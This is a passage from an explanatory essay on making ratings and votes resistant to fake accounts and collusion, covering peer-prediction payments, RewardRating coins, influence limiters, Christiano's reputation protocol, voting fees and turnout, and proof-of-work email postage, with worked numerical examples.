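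Honest clients still get paid fairly often, because even a good plumber occasionally disappoints someone. They earn about $1.82 on average, so this protection costs the site roughly 30% more than the scheme with two raters. A cheaper version allows a stable agreement to lie but ensures that the liars earn no more than they would by being honest.

Better-organised groups are harder to stop. If raters compare notes before they report, no payments can give all of them a strict reason to be honest. A rater who already knows the other three reports knows what each answer will earn her, whatever her own experience was. If the raters agree on their answers before they hire the plumber, and can assign some to praise him and others to complain, they always have a stable way to lie. The site can only try to make lying less profitable than honesty for some of them.

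A site can do more if some raters are always honest. Jurca and Faltings looked for payments that would make honesty the best choice for each colluder, whatever the other colluders reported. They proved that no such payments exist when more than half of the raters collude. In 5,000 randomly generated cases, protection against groups of up to a third of the raters cost almost nothing extra, but the cost rose exponentially for larger groups.

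A person with several accounts cares only about their combined earnings, so he can let one account lose money to help another, much as allies can share the cost of a vote. In theory, the site can set payments that make honesty his best choice even if he controls all the reports but one, as long as that one is honest. But with six reports on a plumber, the most the site might have to pay for a single report is $45.54 if he controls three of them and $5,569 if he controls five. Even then, he might lose as little as $1 by lying.

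This result assumes that each account has its own experience with the plumber, and that its owner wants only to earn as much as possible from the site. A promoter's fake accounts have never hired the plumber, and the seller pays him. Under the simple scheme with a $1.34 charge, he could even profit from the site by praising a bad plumber if his accounts submitted more than about 85% of the reports, because they would mostly match each other. An honest client who complained would then lose about $1.

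Rewarding agreement has worked on simpler tasks. In the ESP Game, two strangers saw the same image and scored points when they typed the same label. Jurca and Faltings report that the game produced an impressive number of labels. But they warn that players could cheat by agreeing to type "a" or "the" every time, and that even honest players had reason to choose obvious labels such as "person". Lists of banned words and a Google version that gave more points for rarer labels partly addressed these problems. Employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, can pay a worker only if another gives the same answer.

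These examples are only weak evidence that peer prediction could protect votes. Few people gain anything by mislabelling a photograph, whereas a seller may gain a lot from a false rating.

### Investing in a future score

*RewardRating* (Vakilinia, Faizian and Khalili, 2021) proposes testing votes against later ones. To give a restaurant four stars, a rater buys a four-star coin, and the restaurant's score is the average star value of all the coins people hold. In the paper's main example, a coin costs $2, and its owner can sell it back for $1 and withdraw the rating.

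The other dollar is a fee, which the site shares among people who already hold coins for that restaurant. Only holders whose coins are on the same side of the current average as the new coin get a share, and those whose coins are closer to the new rating get more. Someone who thinks a restaurant deserves a higher score can therefore buy a high coin and make money if later raters agree.

Suppose a restaurant has four one-star coins, four two-star coins, two three-star coins and one four-star coin, for an average of 2. The owner buys a five-star coin, which raises the average to 2.25. He pays a $1 fee, of which 50 cents goes to the holder of the four-star coin and 25 cents to the holder of each three-star coin.

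Vakilinia and colleagues argue that attackers won't profit from honest raters. If fake ratings make the score too high, honest raters will buy coins for lower ratings, and their fees will go to others who gave low ratings.

However, the formula lets an attacker collect his own fees. When the owner buys a second five-star coin, his first one earns back half of the fee. He gets back two thirds on the third coin and about 95% on the tenth. Ten coins cost him $20 and raise the score from 2 to 3.43. He recovers about $7.30 of the fees and can eventually sell the coins for $10, so he loses only about $2.70. But he has to leave the $10 invested as long as he wants to keep the higher score.

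Other people can profit from his campaign too. A speculator who expects it can buy a five-star coin first and collect part of the fees. Vakilinia and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the attack more expensive, but the speculator's coin also pushes the score in the direction the attacker wants. Genuine fans who buy five-star coins later will pay most of their fees to the owner.

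Whoever buys the most coins has the most influence on the score. If honest raters hold 100 one-star coins, an attacker can raise the average to 3 with 100 five-star coins and to 4.5 with 700. Honest raters in the minority still keep their coins and earn fees from people who agree with them.

Vakilinia and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't want to invest can't vote. Investors may also lose interest in popular restaurants, where they have to share each fee with many others. RewardRating was still a design when the paper appeared, and its results come from calculations, not from real raters.

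### Influence earned by a good record

A site can also make voters risk influence instead of money. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises Resnick and Sami's "influence limiter", which gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more by making recommendations more accurate.

Suppose a site predicts a 50% chance that Tom will like a film. Ann rates it highly, which would normally raise the prediction to 70%. That change would make the prediction more accurate if Tom later likes the film and less accurate if he doesn't. The site limits how far Ann can move the prediction so that the harm she might do never exceeds the net good she has already done plus a small starting allowance.

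If the site measures error as the squared difference between its prediction and the result, moving its prediction from 50% to 70% could add 0.24 to the error. If Ann's starting allowance is 0.001, the site will move its prediction only to about 50.1%. But if Tom likes the film, her allowance roughly doubles. If she is right on nine such ratings in a row, the tenth will count in full.

Ann has to rate early to earn influence this way. Someone who copies her rating once the prediction is at 70% doesn't change the prediction and gets no credit. So an attacker can't earn influence for a hundred accounts by having them repeat other people's ratings. He could earn it by giving useful ratings, but the harm he could then do would be limited to the good he had already done plus the accounts' starting allowances.

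The site chooses the most damage it will accept, *c*, and the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand, *n*, then gives each account a starting allowance of *c*/*n*. An attacker with up to *n* accounts can then do at most *c* of net damage, no matter how many raters are honest or what share of the votes he controls.

This protection also loses information from honest newcomers, because their ratings have little influence until they have proved themselves. Resnick and Sami show that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to the logarithm of *n*/*c*. In the example with Tom, withstanding a thousand times as many fake accounts would require each newcomer to make only about ten more correct ratings.

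They also proved that no system with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of roughly this size. An informed newcomer looks just like a lucky guesser at first, so a site that limits one has to limit the other. A site would have to ignore everybody to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, so the influence limiter still needs accounts to cost something.

The proof counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker might do more damage by misleading later predictions. The site also needs Tom's own honest opinion as a test. If the site made the same predictions for a whole group that included the attacker's accounts, those accounts could confirm each other's ratings. These guarantees are mathematical, and the summary includes no results from a working site.

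### Protecting honest people who rarely meet

The influence limiter works when the same rater advises the same person many times. In large communities, people may rarely deal with the same stranger twice. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) offers a guarantee for this harder case.

In one of Christiano's examples, users can do each other favours. On average, the receiver gains a little more from a favour than the giver loses by doing it, but some favours turn out to be worthless. If Bob says he got nothing from Alice, other users can't tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

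Christiano's protocol at first lets everyone interact with everyone else. After each interaction, the users report how much they gained or lost, and a learning algorithm adjusts the probability that it will let each pair interact in future. In the long run, honest users do nearly as well as if they had known from the start who was honest and interacted only with each other.

This holds even if most users are dishonest and coordinate their attack. It also holds for every group of honest users at once, so fans of horror films and fans of romances can both get good recommendations from the same system. A group that controls most of the votes can't impose its opinion on the rest, because the protocol also tracks how each honest group's interactions turn out.

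But the guarantee allows each dishonest account to do some damage. If users have *k* interactions each on average, the limit on the damage per account is proportional to

largest possible loss from one interaction × *k*^(2/3).

The limit quadruples when the number of interactions grows eightfold. Under the influence limiter, the limit for each fake account stays fixed however long the account remains active. Christiano proved that no protocol for this setting can reduce the damage below a multiple of *k*^(1/2), because honest users need that much bad experience to identify a dishonest user.

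Christiano calls the protocol "far from practical". With plausible figures, users might need tens of thousands of interactions each before the guarantee was worth much, though better proofs could reduce this to hundreds. The protocol advises people whether to deal with a particular merchant, but not which of several to choose. It also assumes that some users will follow the rules even though they could gain by understating how much they benefited from an interaction.

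The limit on damage is too loose to discourage someone from opening many fake accounts. Christiano suggests that newcomers put down a deposit before each interaction with an established user. The deposit would be at least as much as that user could lose, and the newcomer might get it back if the interaction went well. Attackers could then recover their money only by becoming useful members of the community, but honest newcomers would need enough money to pay the deposit.

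## Who stops voting when votes cost something?

A deposit keeps out honest people who can't spare the money, even if they would get it back. A fee also keeps out people who could afford it but don't think their vote is worth the price. How much this matters depends on who stops voting and how many honest votes an attacker still has to outnumber.

### The voter's calculation

Someone who cares only about the result should vote if

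chance of changing the result × value of the result > cost of voting.

A single vote matters only if it breaks a tie or creates one. If *n* other people vote and each is equally likely to support either side, one more vote raises its side's chance of winning by about 1/√(2π*n*). That is 4 percentage points with 100 other voters, 0.4 with 10,000 and 0.04 with a million. If winning is worth $1 to someone, voting is worth about 4 cents to them with 100 other voters and 0.04 cents with a million.

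As people drop out, the remaining votes become more likely to matter, so turnout stops falling at some point. If winning is worth *v* to everyone and the fee is *c*, about

*v*²/(2π*c*²)

people will vote. With a *v* of $1, that is about 1,600 people at a fee of 1 cent and 16 at a fee of 10 cents. The number is the same whether the site has ten thousand users or a million.

Real turnout would usually be higher, because people also vote out of habit, duty or a wish to help. *Altruism and Voting* (Evren, 2012) models voters who weigh their own cost against what their vote might do for everybody. Suppose choosing the better of two options would be worth $1 to each of 10,000 people, and one vote has a 0.4% chance of deciding the outcome. That vote is worth 0.4 cents to the voter but $40 to the group. Someone who cares about each stranger's gain 1% as much as their own would pay up to about 40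 cents to vote.

### When abstention helps

In 2004, Tilman Börgers argued that some abstention can be good, because each person who votes makes it less likely that anyone else's vote will decide the result. People ignore this effect on others, so too many of them vote (Ghosal and Lockwood 2004, *Costly Voting and Inefficient Participation*). Börgers showed that if people disagree only because their tastes differ, everyone does better under voluntary voting than compulsory voting.

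Suppose 11 colleagues are choosing between two restaurants. Each is equally likely to prefer either one, getting their way is worth 1, and voting costs 0.15. If all of them have to vote, each gets their way 62% of the time, which leaves 0.47 after the cost. Tossing a coin would give them 0.5. If voting is voluntary, nobody can do worse than 0.5, because someone who doesn't vote still gets their way half the time. Those who vote have more influence because others abstain.

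This is a case against forcing people to vote when voting is already a burden, but a weaker case for adding a fee. In this model, a fee would reduce turnout, but the people who still voted would pay more than their extra influence was worth, so the group could benefit only if it got the money back. Drexl and Kleiner reach a similar conclusion in *Why Voting?* about committees that accept or reject proposals. If payments go to outsiders, then for a broad class of preferences the members do best by using no money and requiring a fixed majority.

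Reviews differ from restaurant choices because a reviewer may know something that would help everyone. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of correctly identifying the better of two products. The majority of three independent reviewers is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If a correct choice is worth $1 to each of 10,000 readers, the fourth and fifth reviewers add about $530 of value, but only about 5 cents per reader. If these two reviewers think only of their own purchases, a 10-cent fee will keep both from reviewing.

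Börgers warned that for such cases "one cannot expect as clear-cut results as we obtain here". Ghosal and Lockwood found that when people vote on their information rather than their tastes, too few take part, and compulsory voting can be better for everyone. Their main model assumes that people decide whether to vote before they know both their own taste and the evidence. But reviewers have usually used the product already, so they know both. The result is then more mixed. It would help if more people whose taste and evidence agree voted, and fewer people whose taste and evidence conflict.

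Turnout can also be too low when votes reflect only tastes. Krasa and Polborn (2005) changed Börgers's model so that nobody knows in advance how popular each option is, and found that too few people vote in a large electorate. Subsidizing voters can make the option with the greater total benefit almost certain to win, at almost no cost per person.

### When the keenest people vote

A voting cost can improve a decision if it keeps away the people who care least. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015) identifies conditions under which this effect makes majority rule choose the option with the greater total benefit in a large election.

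Suppose 9,000 people would each gain $1 if option A won, and 1,000 people would each gain $18 if B won. B's supporters have twice as much at stake in total, but B loses by 9 to 1 if everybody votes. Now suppose voting takes some trouble, and the cost to each person is spread evenly between zero and $1. Only about 36 of A's supporters and 58 of B's will find voting worthwhile, and B will win about 99% of the time. The cost has much the same effect as quadratic voting, although each person has only one vote.

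In their 2012 draft, Krishna and Morgan prove that the side with more at stake becomes certain to win as such an electorate grows. This holds only under simple majority rule. If A needed two thirds of the votes, the result would give four times as much weight to the interests of B's supporters, because B would need fewer votes than A to win and its supporters would also have more reason to vote.

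The proof assumes that some people find voting almost costless, and that the cost of voting is unrelated to what people want or how much they want it. Kaplow and Kominers (2024) also mention the second assumption in describing this line of research. The published paper shows that majority rule can choose the option with the smaller total benefit when the proof's conditions fail.

With a flat fee, no one's cost of voting is close to zero. The next table adds a 10-cent fee to the example and shows how many fake votes an attacker would need to give A at least a 95% chance of winning, if each fake account costs 10 cents and the honest voters don't expect an attack.

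| | No fee | Fee of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters who vote | About 36 | None |
| B's supporters who vote | About 58 | 4 or 5 |
| Chance that B wins without an attack | 99% | 99% |
| Fake votes needed | 38 | 9 |
| Attack cost | $3.80 | $1.80 |

The fee doubles the price of a fake vote but cuts the number needed by three quarters, so the attack becomes cheaper. The example exaggerates the fall in turnout because it assumes that people vote only to change the result, but the same comparison applies to any site. If a fake account costs 10 cents, a 10-cent fee protects a score only if it drives away fewer than about half of the honest votes. If a fake account costs $3, the same fee raises the price of a fake vote by only 3%, and losing a twentieth of the honest votes would outweigh that increase.

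### A theorem against charges

Ehrlich and Guzova (2020), in *KRNC*, argue that any charge for taking part in a vote risks giving attackers an advantage. Their subject is blockchains, whose participants vote on which transactions to record and earn a reward for voting.

Suppose taking part costs $2 and normally earns $3. If enough dishonest people join to mount an attack, the currency loses value and honest participants earn only $1, while the attackers earn $6, including what they steal. Honest people who expect an attack therefore stay away, because they would lose $1, while dishonest people join because they would gain $4. If taking part were free, honest people would join even if they expected an attack, because they would still gain $1.

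Dishonest people can behave honestly whenever an attack wouldn't benefit them, so they never do worse than honest participants. Ehrlich and Guzova conclude from this that a charge can drive away honest people alone but never dishonest people alone. They prove that only a cost of zero guarantees a safe result, provided honest people are a large enough majority of the population.

The theorem depends on assumptions that often fail on rating sites. One is that dishonest people expect, on average, at least as large a reward as honest people. Ehrlich and Guzova add this assumption to exclude cases in which only honest people take part, but such cases exist. If a prankster would pay 3 cents to vote and an honest reader would pay 5, a charge of 4 cents deters only the prankster.

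This part of the paper also leaves out Sybil attacks, so each person pays once and votes once. The theorem therefore fits the paid promoter who gained a lot from a single endorsement much better than it fits someone who has to buy votes in bulk. A small charge may deter the bulk buyer without driving away honest voters.

A zero fee doesn't guarantee full turnout on a website either, because voting still takes time. Mohaisen and Kim estimate that, on sites where voting is free, at most about 1% of honest users vote on an item. Ehrlich and Guzova's theorem shows that an attack is possible whenever there is a charge, but not that one is likely. They work for a company with patent applications on a zero-cost alternative, which is another reason to check their assumptions.

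These objections don't undermine their point about turnout. If 10% of a site's users are dishonest and all of them vote, honest voters are sure to outnumber them only if more than 20% of all users vote. Ehrlich and Guzova illustrate the danger with a Dutch prize for book of the year. In 2005, 92,000 people voted, up from 40,000 the year before, and an identity register limited each person to one vote. A group that supported a new translation of the Bible got its members to vote. Turnout among everyone else was low, so the translation received more than 70% of the votes without the help of fake accounts, even though it was ineligible because it was not a work of Dutch literature.

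Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, suggest a defence that doesn't charge voters. In their example, two fake accounts vote for a change that three honest people oppose, but two of the three don't vote, so the change passes by 2–1. If the organisers add two imaginary votes for leaving things as they are, the change fails by 3–2. The imaginary votes also make it harder for honest people to change anything. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule offers a better compromise if any honest voters might not vote.

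### Losing the moderate opinions

Charging for votes may be useful in a choice between two options if it deters people who hardly care which one wins. But when a site averages star ratings, the opinions of people who found a product merely acceptable are worth counting, and those people have little reason to pay to give them.

Suppose 10 out of 100 buyers love a product and would give it five stars, 85 find it acceptable and would give it three, and 5 hate it and would give it one. If everyone rates it, the average is 3.1. If a 10-cent fee stops the 85 in the middle from rating it, the average rises to 3.7, and a product that most buyers found ordinary appears to divide opinion. A reader who knew about the fee could guess that moderate buyers had stayed silent, but not how many.

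Lafky (2014), in *Why do people rate?*, studied the cost of rating in a laboratory market. He varied the payoffs so that a rating could affect only other buyers or only the seller, which separated the wish to inform buyers from the wish to reward or punish sellers. Both the cost of rating and the quality of the product affected whether people rated. The average rating from people who still rate can therefore be misleading even if they are all honest.

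Free ratings can also influence the people who receive them. *The impact of peer ratings on cooperation* describes a laboratory game in which players decided how much to contribute to a common fund. They contributed more when they could rate each other for free, even though the ratings were anonymous and did not affect anyone's later reputation.

Sites that want more ratings can pay for them instead of charging. In *Experimenting with Incentives for Information Transmission*, Lafky and Wilson point out that many people may share nothing without an incentive. They compare three incentives by the quantity and quality of the information they produce. Quantity and quality can conflict, as with the bonus for customers in Carboni's scheme.

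### Postage for email

Spam is profitable because email costs almost nothing to send. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle would take a lot of computing to solve, but the recipient's computer could check the answer easily. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard such a puzzle would have to be to deter spam.

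They first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each computer cost about $1 a day to own and run, and they assumed he wanted a profit of $1 a day from each. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per message and might do so again. At that rate, he would need to send 2,000 messages a day from each computer. A puzzle that took 43 seconds to solve for each message would limit him to that number.

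But spammers also use other people's computers, which they take over with viruses. If they controlled a million of them, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. Each computer could then send only 250 messages a day.

Even that limit seems generous for the average computer, which sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, but some honest people send far more. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to see how many would exceed each limit. For the first puzzle, they assumed that honest senders' computers could be up to four times slower than the spammer's.

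| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer takes over a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people turn on their computers shortly before they send their email, while a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all day. So the puzzles would prevent some honest people from sending some of their email, while spam for the most profitable products would still make money. Spammers would also be using the processing power of other people's infected computers to solve their puzzles.

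Puzzles do little to protect votes either. Moving a model to first place on Chatbot Arena took about 206,000 questions and votes. Solving a 43-second puzzle for each would take one computer 103 days and cost about $103 at Laurie and Clayton's prices. An honest user would have to wait 43 seconds for every question or vote.

Liu replied in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that unknown senders and recent spammers should get a hard puzzle, and senders with a good record an easy one. Liu simulated this with a filter that recognises 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders 52. At 52 seconds each, an honest sender's computer could send about 1,660 messages a day instead of 250. (CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* discusses a 2006 version of the argument by Liu and L. Jean Camp.)

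Liu took his benchmarks from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, which contained an arithmetic error. The case for giving senders puzzles of different difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figures, but it does depend on how good the filter is. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average person received 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day. A filter that caught 99% of the spam would let through less than one spam message a day without any puzzles, which is close to their 1% target. A weaker filter would leave more spam for the puzzles to stop, but it would also give more spammers the easier puzzles.

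The scheme is also hard on newcomers. Liu defends this by citing a security company's finding that more than 95% of email from unknown addresses was malicious. A discussion forum where most newcomers are honest would have less justification for charging them a rate meant for spammers.

### Ability to pay

Suppose a town is voting on whether to turn a park into a car park. The 600 people who want to keep the park earn $80 a day, and the 400 who want the car park earn $800 a day. Everyone would give up one day's pay to get their way, and everyone thinks their vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result. Voting is worth 80 cents to each supporter of the park and $8 to each supporter of the car park. The park survives by 600–400 if voting is free, but only the supporters of the car park vote if it costs $1.

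Both groups would make the same sacrifice to vote, but the fee is charged in dollars. This violates Krishna and Morgan's assumption that the cost of voting is unrelated to what people want. A site with users around the world would have the same problem on a larger scale, since $1 is six minutes' work for someone who earns $10 an hour and an hour's work for someone who earns $1 an hour.

When voting requires time or computation instead of money, different people are at a disadvantage. A long form is a smaller burden for a retired person than for someone with two jobs. Computing puzzles favour people with fast machines. Laurie and Clayton note that a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a good desktop computer in 2004 could take over an hour on a handheld one, although puzzles that rely on memory instead of processor speed can narrow the gap to a factor of four.

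A site could charge poorer users less, but it would have to know their incomes, and attackers would claim to be poor. It could also collect a fee from every voter and share the money equally among all users, which would leave the average user no worse off but would also pay a share to each fake account.

### Sparing honest voters

A site could reduce the burden on honest people in three ways. It can make the first vote on each item free, as Wagman and Conitzer's rules require, and charge only for further votes. It can replace the fee with an equal vote budget. Or it can charge once for each account and leave the votes free.

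The table compares them with a simple fee over one month. The casual voter wants to vote on 1 item and the regular on 50. The attacker wants 100 extra votes per item, and fake accounts cost him 10 cents each before any charge by the site. Each account can vote only once on an item, except under the free first vote.

| Scheme | Casual voter | Regular voter | Attack on 1 item | Attack on 20 items |
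|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per vote | Pays $0.10 | Pays $5 | $20 | $210 |
| First vote on each item free, then 10 cents | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | $10 | $10 |
| Budget of 10 votes a month | Pays nothing | Loses 40 votes | $10 | $20 |
| $5 per account, votes free | Pays $5 | Pays $5 | $510 | $510 |

A free first vote removes the fee for nearly all honest people, who rarely want to vote twice on the same item. But, as with quadratic voting, an attacker can avoid the charge for further votes by opening more accounts.

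Giving everyone the same number of votes treats rich and poor alike. If unused votes expire, people who care only slightly have no reason to hold back after voting on the items they care about most, so turnout need not collapse as it does with a fee. The limit mainly affects people who read a lot, since they may run out of votes.

The charge per account is by far the strongest defence in the table. Unlike a fee per vote, it also gives people who have joined no reason to keep a moderate opinion to themselves, because the $5 is gone whether they vote or not. But it is the worst scheme for casual voters, many of whom would never join, and for people to whom $5 is a lot of money. Introducing it would burden existing sites less than the table implies if they exempted established members, although attackers could then try to buy or steal those members' accounts.

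Payment can also be optional. Adam Back, who invented the best-known email puzzle, wrote in 2004 that he was using it to keep filters from discarding honest messages, without requiring it from everyone. A rating site could similarly give full weight to votes from newcomers who pay, and less weight to other newcomers' votes until their accounts have built up a record. Newcomers who couldn't afford the charge would have less influence at first, but they could still vote.
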